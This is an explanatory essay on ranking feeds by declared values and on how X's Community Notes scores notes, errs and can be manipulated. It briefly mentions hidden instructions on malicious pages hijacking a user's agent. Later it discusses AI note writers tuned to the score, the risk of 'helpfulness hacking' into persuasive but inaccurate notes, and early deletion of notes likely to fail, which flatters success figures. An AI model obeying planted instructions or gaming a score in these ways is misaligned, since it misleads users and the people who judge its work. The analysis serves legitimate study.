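A user could ask the agent why a post appeared, correct a misunderstanding, and expect the feed to change at once. Alice, who wanted to learn French in the evenings, could say so, even though learning French is not one of Schwartz's 19 values. The agent could also remember what it had shown, so a tenant could ask to hear the landlords' side now and then. Because the agent reads posts itself, it would not need to track the behaviour of millions of people, so a small company or the user's own device could run it independently of any platform.

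Lazar and colleagues propose a research programme that has yet to produce a tested product. They accept that nobody has shown that language models can represent a person's values stably over a long period, that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its choice, and that there is "no easy solution" to the effort such conversations demand. A malicious page could also contain hidden instructions that take over an agent holding a detailed model of its user, a risk they consider serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. The near-even split between interview-built and baseline feeds in the 2026 elicitation experiment also suggests that a conversation alone does not identify what people want to see.

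### Where declared values stand on the five questions

Setting a value slider often takes more reflection than tapping "satisfied" after a video. Epstein told 404 Media that stating values means stopping to think about what you care about. But this is a judgement about what matters in general, and a value label isn't enough reason to pay attention to a particular post. A post can express equality and still be false, dull or repetitive. A platform could address this by combining values with measures of accuracy and relevance. The experiments on X did so crudely, by re-ranking posts that X's algorithm had already picked. With this approach, the declared values explain only part of why a post appears.

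The judgement is also only partly the user's, because researchers chose the 19 values and a model labels the posts that express them. Personal calibration helps with the labels. Users may have had no say in a societal objective, so it has to be justified by how the society chose it.

Value sliders do worst when a user's circumstances change. The tenant who buys a flat probably still values equality as much as before, so posts about rent keep the same score. Surveys respond slowly to the change, and sliders may not respond at all. This stability also protects users from passing moods, since an evening of watching party videos would not alter Alice's settings. An agent could in principle adapt to new circumstances and still ignore passing moods, because Alice could tell it about a new plan and it would not need to learn from her scrolling.

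Whether ranking by declared values would survive a fall in retention depends on who runs it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect platforms to use values alongside engagement, and acknowledge that engagement often decides what gets launched. Some evidence suggests that the two need not conflict. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports experiments in which people were less tempted by recommendations based on what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them less, but felt that their time was better spent and were more inclined to use the service again. Users can also partly avoid the platform's incentives. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes a browser extension from the X researchers that re-ranks feeds by stated values. Its makers have no retention target, but it can only reorder posts that X has sent.

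Nobody has yet run value ranking at a scale that would give creators much reason to adapt. If someone did, creators might post more slogans like the one in the tenant's feed, since it is easier to write that everyone deserves a home than to explain a rent law. Even if they didn't, ranking strongly by a user's own values could narrow the feed. Epstein called the prospect of value echo chambers "very scary". Lazar and colleagues think the fear is exaggerated, because most people don't choose echo chambers when they are free to, and users can instruct an agent to include variety. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down compared with the rest of the population, or mixing in posts that go against a user's values but that people with many different outlooks appreciate.

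## How Community Notes scores approval across opposing groups

Bridging rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and Community Notes was the first system to use it at scale. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can see which score determines whether a note appears.

### Who writes and rates the notes

A note is usually one or two sentences of context with a link to a source. If a post claims that a new rent law bans all rent increases, a note might point out that the law only caps increases at 3% a year, and link to the law's text. Volunteers called contributors write the notes and rate one another's as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and a history of following its rules. Since July 2025, contributors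 have also been able to submit notes written by language models, and people rate these notes in the same way.

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. An early version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter replaced this rule. Contributors choose which notes to rate, and mostly rate those they come across while using Twitter normally, so an author's followers are more likely than other people to rate notes on that author's posts. A large group may also find a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. Requiring 84% approval instead of 51% doesn't change who rates a note, and outside researchers had warned that organised groups could exploit the rule. X's current guide for contributors, *Introduction*, says that the system "doesn't work by majority rules".

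### The model behind the score

The replacement uses matrix factorization, a method that became famous through a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. The data form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Nearly all the cells are empty, because most people never rate most notes. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and the model predicts each rating with a sum:

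predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The global mean is how favourable ratings are in general.
- The rater intercept is how much more or less generous this rater is than others.
- The rater factor is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, with opposing viewpoints on either side of zero.
- The note factor is the side of that scale the note appeals to, and how strongly. Multiplying the two factors raises the prediction for raters on the note's side and lowers it for raters on the other side.
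- The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms do not explain.

A film service would use the predictions to recommend different films to different customers. Community Notes has to make one decision for everybody, so it uses the note intercept as the note's score instead. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. In the 2022 version, a note at −0.08 or below counted as "not helpful", and anything in between needed more ratings.

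The model learns the scale of viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being told what the viewpoints are or which party a rater supports. In a request for advice about expanding its own version of the system, Meta (2025) describes three contributors who rate five notes about football videos. Alex and Harshita find all five helpful, and Maria finds none helpful. The model can predict these ratings by giving Alex and Harshita positive factors, Maria a negative one and the notes positive ones. If all three then rate a sixth note helpful, no single note factor can explain their agreement, because a factor that raises Alex's predicted rating lowers Maria's. The model has to raise the note's intercept instead.

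Meta's example is a little too simple, because Maria's ratings could also be explained by a low rater intercept, meaning that she is hard to please. Her ratings would be clearer evidence of a different viewpoint if she also liked notes that Alex and Harshita reject. Across millions of ratings, the strongest pattern of this kind becomes the scale. On X, the scale turned out to be roughly left against right, according to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on an online forum. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, and X still uses only one scale.

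The model fits all these values together by penalised least squares, choosing the ones that make a total as small as possible. For each rating, it squares the difference between the predicted and actual rating, then adds 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. These penalties limit how far a few ratings can move the values. For example, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that they keep a new rater's factor close to zero, so the model treats the rater as neutral until there are enough ratings to place them.

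Twitter penalized intercepts five times as heavily as factors. As a result, when a note's support could come from either its quality or its raters' viewpoint, the model attributes much of that support to viewpoint.

### The same ten votes from different people

For example, suppose the raters' other ratings have already fixed their values, placing some raters at +0.5 on the scale of viewpoints and others at −0.5. The global mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.2 for every rater. A "helpful" rating is 1, so the note's intercept and factor have to account for the other 0.8.

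If ten raters at +0.5 all call the note helpful, the model looks for the intercept i and factor g that minimise the following cost for each rating:

(0.8 − i − 0.5g)² + 0.15i² + 0.03g²

The answer is an intercept of 0.33 and a factor of 0.83. The factor contributes 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.42, so the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.33 + 0.42 = 0.95, which is close to the actual rating of 1. Using the intercept alone would more than double the cost, from 0.040 to 0.083. The same calculation for two other sets of raters gives quite different scores:

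| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters at +0.5 say "helpful" | 100% | 0.83 | 0.33 | No |
| Five at +0.5 and five at −0.5 say "helpful" | 100% | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Five at +0.5 say "helpful", five at −0.5 say "not helpful" | 50% | 0.89 | 0.26 | No |

The first two notes have unanimous approval, and the old 84% rule would have recommended both, but only the second has approval from both opposing groups. Giving the second note a positive factor would improve the prediction for half of its raters and worsen it for the other half, so the model leaves the factor at zero and attributes the approval to the note itself.

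Everyone who rated the first note has the same viewpoint, so their ratings don't distinguish a good note from a merely partisan one. Because the penalties are unequal, the note's intercept is too low for X to show it. If both penalties were 0.15, the intercept would be 0.57 and X would show the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose this caution because they thought it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one.

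Bridging doesn't require equal numbers from each side. If nine raters at +0.5 and one at −0.5 all say "helpful", the intercept is 0.59. Replacing a single supporter with one from the other side raises the score from 0.33 to well above the threshold, so an organised group benefits from appearing to have members on both sides.

The example simplifies the live system by applying the penalty to each rating, so a hundred raters divided in the same proportions would produce the same scores as ten. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that X's current penalty on a note's intercept works much as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that gave no sign it was better than average. Under this penalty, the second note would score 0.42 instead of 0.70. With only five ratings instead of ten, split in the same proportions, it would score 0.29 and stay hidden.

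A low score can therefore mean that too few people have rated a note, even if those who did thought well of it. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring model and examined about 530,000 notes that still needed more ratings and failed only on the intercept. About a third of these notes would eventually pass if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had.

X now also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which would exclude the first and third notes in the example whatever their intercepts. A note that passes every test appears after a short delay, and its status can change until the note is two weeks old. Notes can also qualify for publication under other models, including one for notes with few ratings.

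The main score, the intercept, seems to separate notes by something other than their politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) analyzed 1.57 million notes and found that the intercept distinguished published notes from rejected ones, while a note's position on the scale of viewpoints did no better than chance. The result for the intercept is unsurprising, since X uses it to decide which notes to publish.

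### How Twitter tested it

In Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes and 7,544 people rated them. Half of the notes had four ratings or fewer, too few for a reliable score. Wojcik and colleagues therefore dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, and ran the model twice. After the first run, they checked how often each rater had matched the resulting labels, counting only ratings made before anyone could see a label so that people couldn't improve their record by copying. They then removed raters who had matched less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and ran the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters. Many of those removed were probably careless, but the filters would also have removed someone who was often right when the consensus was wrong.

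The team then surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors, showing some only a potentially misleading tweet and others the tweet with a note. In December 2021, they used the survey to compare notes picked by eight methods. People who saw a note picked by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. For notes picked by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%, the same as the average for all notes in the survey.

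The notes picked by matrix factorization were also more popular than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The model had no information about anyone's party, so this suggests that the scale it learned from contributors' ratings corresponds to a political division among ordinary users.

The 41% figure probably overstates the effect, because Twitter used this survey to choose the method, and the best result in a comparison is usually partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. That survey included some notes that scored too low for Twitter to show, which may also have weakened the result. It did not include the 84% rule for comparison. The notes were about equally effective for both parties. The method narrowed the gap in how helpful each party found the notes, but nearly 80% of Democrats still found the selected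 notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

The notes changed people's minds about a tweet's specific claim much more than about the tweet as a whole. When the survey asked whether the tweet was accurate, the notes made no significant difference to people's answers. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. For example, someone might learn that the rent law only caps increases and still think the post was right about landlords.

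### Growth and adoption

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and members of X's team, reports that contributors to Community Notes had submitted 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes by late January 2025. Almost 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes were public. Another 4.0% had been rated not helpful, and 88.1% needed more ratings. By late 2026 the model covered about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X recalculated the scores every hour.

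Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, at first using X's published algorithm. TikTok opened its version, Footnotes, to American users in July 2025 with nearly 80,000 contributors (Presser, 2025, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*). Google has tried notes on YouTube. The matrix factorization that X and Meta use is the only publicly disclosed bridging algorithm for fact-checking that Selvam and colleagues know of, so outsiders can't judge how closely the other systems resemble it.

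In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. It said it had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only about one published note for every 28 contributors. Audience size is also a poor measure of how much misinformation the notes reach. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

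### What a note does to the spread of a post

There is good evidence that a note reduces the spread of the post it appears on. When Twitter showed notes to only some users, chosen at random, those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Wojcik and colleagues think the true effect was larger, because they couldn't always tell who had seen a note.

Later studies have measured the effect on whole posts. Outside researchers can't assign notes at random, so some compare a post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. According to Laprevotte's summary of three studies, notes reduced reshares by 45% to 62%. These figures may be higher than Twitter's partly because the effect builds up as a post spreads. Someone who decides not to share a post also prevents their followers from sharing it further.

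The effect on misinformation as a whole is much smaller, because notes arrive late. On X they appear 26 hours after the post on average, and earlier research found that about 80% of a post's engagement had usually happened by the time a note became visible. If a note halved the remaining 20%, it would reduce the total by only a tenth. Laprevotte also cites a study of the programme's gradual introduction, which found that it reduced overall engagement with misinformation only to a limited extent. Notes work where they appear, but most misleading posts either never get one or get it after most of their audience has seen them.

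### Why agreement can be evidence of quality

Poynter (2025) observes that the programme measures success only by whether people with a variety of perspectives find a note helpful. The score does not include a measure of accuracy. The argument for treating agreement between them as a sign of quality is that people on opposite sides tend to make different mistakes. A landlord may be too quick to approve a note that makes tenants look foolish, and a tenant may do the same for a note about landlords. If both approve of the same note, bias is less likely to be the reason.

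Suppose, for illustration, that half of all notes are accurate, and that landlords and tenants each call an accurate note helpful 80% of the time. The other half are inaccurate in ways that favor landlords, who call them helpful 80% of the time, while tenants do so only 20% of the time. Two "helpful" ratings from landlords leave the chance that a note is accurate at 50%, because accurate and inaccurate notes are equally likely to get them. One "helpful" rating from each side raises that chance to 80%, because an accurate note is four times as likely to get both (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) as an inaccurate one (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16).

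The argument fails when both sides make the same mistake. If a note repeats a medical myth that almost everyone believes, landlords and tenants will approve of it equally often, and their agreement is no evidence that it is true. The argument also requires raters to judge independently and honestly. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, states these conditions in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* and warns that they may not hold where organised networks control many accounts.

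The Board also sees a problem with which groups have to agree. X's model measures disagreement along a single scale, and Meta has given the Board no sign that its own model works differently. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as by party, that scale may capture one division and miss another. A note that repeats a prejudice about a minority could then be scored as having broad agreement because both political camps share the prejudice. The people best placed to object might be too few to affect the score.

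Evidence from X suggests the argument often holds in practice. In research that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and notes matched the conclusions of professional fact-checkers far more often than they contradicted them. Vaccines are a useful test because they are politically contentious, but contributors can usually find an authoritative source about them. The result may not carry over to claims about a politician's motives or the likely effects of a new law.

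### What the score records about reasons

Calling a note helpful is a more informative judgement than saying whether a video was worth your time, because contributors are judging how well the note gives readers a reason to believe or doubt something. Twitter's choice of method also compares well with Meta's search for the survey question that best predicted return visits. Twitter's team tried several ways of scoring notes and kept the one that did best at informing people and appealing across parties. By Klenk's standard, this is close to choosing a method because it reveals reasons. Retention was not one of the criteria for choosing the score, though that doesn't prove X would keep Community Notes if they drove users away.

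The score records that people agree but not why. One contributor may find a note about a rent law helpful because it is correct, another because it is politely worded, and a third because it embarrasses a politician they dislike. All three ratings count as 1. The model infers differences in viewpoint from the pattern of ratings, but that pattern doesn't show whether people who agree have the same reason, or a good one. A vague note that offends nobody could in principle score higher than a precise one that a few people on one side resent.

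Platforms collect some information about raters' reasons. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that contributors can indicate whether a note was relevant, easy to understand or neutral in its language, among other things. Twitter's pilot had a similar optional question. The formula for the note intercept doesn't use these answers. Meta says they help inform its rating system but doesn't explain how. A platform could use them to check whether people on the two sides approve of a note for the same reasons, and whether those reasons concern its accuracy or only its tone, since neutral language makes a correction easier to accept whether or not it is true.

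The notes are also judged by contributors rather than by everyone who reads them. Readers on Meta's platforms can like or dislike a published note, but this doesn't affect whether it stays up. Contributors are volunteers who wanted to check other people's posts, and the Republicans in Twitter's survey thought much less of their choices than the Democrats did. Both X and Meta lock a note's status after two weeks, and even contributors' ratings can't change it after that. If parliament removed the cap on rents a month later, the note saying that the law limits increases to 3% would stay up.

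Community Notes also doesn't change the order of the feed. Meta says that a note doesn't limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it, and X takes no other action against a post with a note unless the post breaks its rules. Predicted engagement still determines where the post about the rent law appears, so the post moves down only if the note leads people to engage with it less. Contributors judge whether the note helps people understand the post, not which posts belong in someone's feed.

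## How the Community Notes score errs and can be gamed

Readers can't tell when X withholds a good note, because they never see it. Researchers can download every note and rating, but they have no agreed list of good notes to compare with X's decisions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by simulating both the notes and the raters.

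### Good notes that stay hidden

Each simulated note had a true helpfulness and a true leaning, and each rater had a viewpoint and a degree of generosity. The raters voted as X's model assumes people do, with some randomness. A typical dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as real ratings on X. The researchers ran X's published code on these ratings and checked its decisions against the true values.

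In a small trial where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the code withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as X's, it usually withheld more than 40% of them, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in how generous they were. Much of the error therefore seems to come from missing ratings.

A platform could easily overlook the good notes it withholds. Suppose that 30 out of 100 notes deserve to appear, and that X shows 18 of them along with two that don't. X has withheld 12 of the 30 good notes, or 40%, but those 12 make up only 15% of the 80 hidden notes. Someone who inspected the hidden notes would probably conclude that the system was working well.

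The simulated system also published unhelpful notes, which made up almost 80% of published notes when the notes were highly partisan. In milder conditions the mistakes mattered less, because most involved notes close to the threshold. Without polarised or dishonest raters, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared.

These simulations share X's assumptions, including the single scale of viewpoints, so Truong and colleagues regard them as the most basic test the algorithm should pass. They can't test whether published notes are accurate, because they define "helpful" as whatever the note intercept is supposed to measure. On X itself, one study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it.

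The researchers then had some raters dishonestly vote against notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the code published only unhelpful notes. Raters who attacked only notes with a particular leaning needed to make up about 20% of all raters. They cut the published share of those notes from around 20% to 1%, and notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate based on leaning, as few as 5% dishonest raters could be enough.

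X filters out raters who often disagree with the final outcomes, which should prevent this. The filter worked in the simulation while dishonest raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed the outcomes, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them.

Five percent of X's 1.5 million raters is 75,000 people, who would be hard to organise in secret. A smaller group might do as much damage to a few notes by concentrating on them, but the simulation didn't test this because it scattered its dishonest raters across notes at random.

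### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps updating a note's score after displaying it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their helpful status, and X stopped displaying them.

Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, and from posts by verified, long-established or widely followed accounts. They were less likely to disappear from posts about science or the economy, and from posts with images or video. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning authors. Notes therefore seem most likely to disappear from some of the posts where a false claim could do the most harm.

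Displaying a note brings in more raters. The number of ratings rose immediately by 39% on average, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but they were also more divided, because people who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive and people who usually disagreed became more critical. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers removed this group's later ratings and ran X's algorithm again, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

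Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised voting rather than poor quality. The rerun is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because removing a note's critics will usually raise its score whether or not they were right. Some notes also pass the threshold through lucky early ratings, and would drop below it as more ratings arrived even if everyone voted honestly. The critics also turned against notes citing high-quality sources, which is stronger evidence because such notes are less likely to be wrong. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the cause is bias, honest disagreement or coordinated attacks.

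Late ratings can also correct mistakes. Selvam and colleagues point out that once a bad note is visible, it attracts new raters, whose ratings can remove it. X now has a stabilisation period in which it gathers more ratings for notes that have provisionally passed. This should make decisions more stable, but it delays notes that already tend to arrive after most people have seen the post.

### Pressure to agree with the outcome

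Agreement between opposing groups is good evidence only if people rate notes independently, and X gives them a reason not to. In September 2022 it introduced a Rating Impact score, which rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this encourages people to guess the outcome instead of saying what they think. They model the choice as a compromise:

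rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight people give their own opinion, and the model assumes that ρ falls as notes become more controversial. Suppose a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.9 but expects the outcome to be 0.3. If ρ is 0.8, the contributor's rating is 0.78. On a more controversial note, where ρ is 0.4, the rating is 0.54, so the system loses much of the information the contributor had.

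The researchers found several changes after September 2022 that fit this account. Raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale moved closer to the middle, with their average distance from it falling from 0.52 to 0.41. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well the notes suited their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

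A more encouraging explanation for that last result is that people had started to judge notes on their merits instead of by political side. The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of Rating Impact, because Twitter opened the programme to the wider public late that year and relaxed its standard for a helpful note at around the same time. The share of posts that received a helpful note therefore rose for all subjects, from about 6% to 20% for uncontroversial topics but only to 13% for controversial ones. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive, and they are better evidence that something changed than that the penalties caused it.

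Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters who are consistent, whether or not they agree with the majority. Their method fits the usual model and measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions. It then refits the model, dividing each rating's weight by the rater's average squared error. Someone whose ratings are usually off by 0.1 would count 25 times as much as someone whose ratings are off by 0.5. A tenant who regularly rejects notes that landlords like would keep their influence, because the model already predicts those rejections.

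On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings with 5.7% lower average error and 28% lower median error than the standard model. However, better predictions of ratings don't necessarily lead to better notes. A person who always supports their own side without reading the notes is very consistent, so the method could give them more influence than a thoughtful rater who is harder to predict.

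### Manufactured agreement

An organised group might also try to get a bad note published by faking support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues used historical data from X to test how far coordinated raters could do this. Among notes that scored below the median, the raters could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. They couldn't lift any note that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful". The test simulated attacks on the core model alone, without X's other safeguards.

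X has since added a defence that uses ratings it solicits through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It calculates a second score from these ratings alone, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings. A group that coordinates its voluntary ratings can't choose which notes X will ask its members to rate. The check presumably works best when many people respond, since a score based on few ratings could differ by chance.

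Selvam and colleagues describe several other safeguards. X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

The same study found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If raters' viewpoints are held fixed, the model in effect fits a line to a graph with viewpoints along the bottom and ratings up the side. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at the neutral viewpoint is the note intercept, which X uses as the score. Suppose that everyone who has rated a note leans moderately towards tenants and likes it. Someone much further to the tenants' side then rates it unhelpful. This pulls down the tenants' end of the line and tilts it up towards the landlords' side, which raises its height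 at the neutral viewpoint and therefore the score. The tenant's objection has also raised the model's estimate of how landlords would rate the note, although no landlord has rated it.

In this example, one person's objection to the note raised its score. This can happen because the score is the intercept of a fitted line, not a tally of judgements. X's requirement for support from both sides should still stop the note from appearing.

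### AI writers and the score they aim for

Coordinated raters try to influence a note's score, and writers can do so too by tailoring the note to what scores well. This has become much easier since X began accepting notes from AI accounts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the think tank R Street covering the seven months to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of notes by AI accounts and 8.9% of notes by people. Most of the rest never received a verdict. Among notes that did, 88.8% of the AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

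The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, which accounted for half of their "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note gave the correct origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke.

AI accounts choose from lists of posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about any post, so these figures don't show that AI accounts write better notes on the same subjects. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13% against 18%), probably because they tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

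Raters' comments suggest why. They were more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources and neutral language, and critics of the AI notes complained less about bias and speculation. But critics were about as likely to call an AI note incorrect (24.0%) as a human one (22.6%). The AI writer seems to have been better at writing notes that people with different views could accept, but not clearly better at avoiding factual errors.

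Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, a single AI system built by X's team, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

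A year earlier, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had described how developers could train a language model directly on the score. A second model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and the note intercept calculated from those predictions would serve as the reward. The researchers, some of whom worked at X, warned that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. It could also make notes converge on a bland, inoffensive style.

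X's Community Writer doesn't follow that plan exactly, but its designers tuned it to maximise the number of notes shown. It works in several stages:

- One model picks posts that are likely to end up with a published note.
- Two language models, one of them trained on what contributors found helpful before, research the post and draft notes.
- Other models reject drafts that are unlikely to succeed.
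- After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

X also lets AI accounts submit more notes a day if their recent notes do well. To score an account, X takes the number of its recent notes that are shown, subtracts the number rated not helpful, and divides by the total number of recent notes. In general, an account that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500.

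The Community Writer makes good use of volunteers' time, since it produced 52% of published notes using only 22% of all ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed one.

However, the filtering makes some failures harder to detect. If an accurate note about a rent law is likely to annoy landlords, the system may reject the draft before anyone can rate it, and the public data would not show that a good note was withheld. Early deletion also removes notes before they receive a verdict, so R Street's comparison of notes that received verdicts would make a writer that deletes its likely failures look more successful than it is.

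Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer by how often its notes appear, how quickly it writes them and how many ratings they need. These measures don't show that the notes are accurate, and the reassuring study of vaccine notes dates from before AI writers joined. The system has some protection against false claims. For posts with images or video, for example, one model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages a note cites, to check that the pages support the note.

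X has also tried giving an AI writer fuller feedback through Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026. A language model drafts each note, and contributors can suggest changes in their own words. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. The model was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and scores improved most when it accepted a challenge to the draft's main claim. That finding comes from only 285 revisions, but it is encouraging because suggestions, unlike ratings, can explain what is wrong with a note. So far X has shown these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because too few contributors rate them.

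### Whether the link to reasons survives optimization

Cross-group approval is harder to fake than a large number of likes. A large group can produce thousands of likes by itself, but it needs apparent support from the other side to get a note published. Bridging therefore keeps its link to reasons under optimization better than engagement does.

The score is computed from rating patterns, which raters can distort by voting dishonestly or guessing the outcome. A writer tuned to the score can exploit it even if every rater is honest.

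A note writer trained on ratings resembles Gorin's Candidate Green, who argued well for whichever positions were popular. It cites good sources because raters reward them, and as long as raters check those sources carefully, readers will usually get good reasons to believe the note. But checking takes time, and a busy volunteer may judge a note by its calm tone and a familiar news agency's name in the link. If notes that only look well sourced earned the same ratings with less research, training on those ratings would not reward the extra research.

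## Applying bridging to whole feeds: design choices and field trials

Community Notes adds context to posts but does not change the order of the feed. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2022, Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow there, proposed using bridging to set that order as well. Ovadya argues that people can turn attention into money and power, so a ranking system helps decide which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. Engagement ranking rewards those who divide people, and Ovadya wants feeds to reward those who bring people together instead, including on divisive topics. Ovadya thinks two better-known reforms, chronological feeds and letting users choose another company's ranking system, would not do this. Chronological feeds favour whoever posts most, and another company's system would still reward division unless it used bridging.

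Wojcik and colleagues quote an early definition of bridging as "positive interactions across diverse audiences". Proponents have since described the goal more broadly as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, which allows for productive conflict as well as cooperation and doesn't require anyone to move to the political centre. A feed is bridging to the extent that it increases this understanding and trust. Showing people more posts from the other side isn't enough, since breaking up echo chambers can increase polarization.

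The definition concerns a feed's effects, but no platform can observe how much trust a single post will create, so designers need a measurable proxy.

### Three ways to measure bridging

The most direct measure of bridging is approval from real people who usually disagree. A platform could group users by how they voted on other posts, work out what share of each group approves of a new post, and score the post by the lower share. Because this method needs only votes, it works in any language. But a new post has no votes, and a post by a tenants' group may never reach enough landlords to show whether they approve of it.

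*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) tested selecting posts by real approval in a controlled experiment. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the design. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on these topics before and after reading a feed of three posts. Some saw posts both sides had approved of, and others saw posts their own side had approved of. The remaining feeds contained random posts, posts with the most engagement of any kind, or posts the researchers expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

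People who saw their own side's favourites ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than those who saw any other feed, yet they rated these posts as more insightful. A platform that ranked posts by survey answers about insight might therefore have chosen the worst of the five feeds. Ranking by approval from both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer together only in some cases. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says bridging "can help promote consensus", which is accurate but could be misread as saying that it always does. The feed designed for accuracy did make beliefs more accurate, so a platform that wants its users to hold accurate beliefs as well as agree may need to aim for both.

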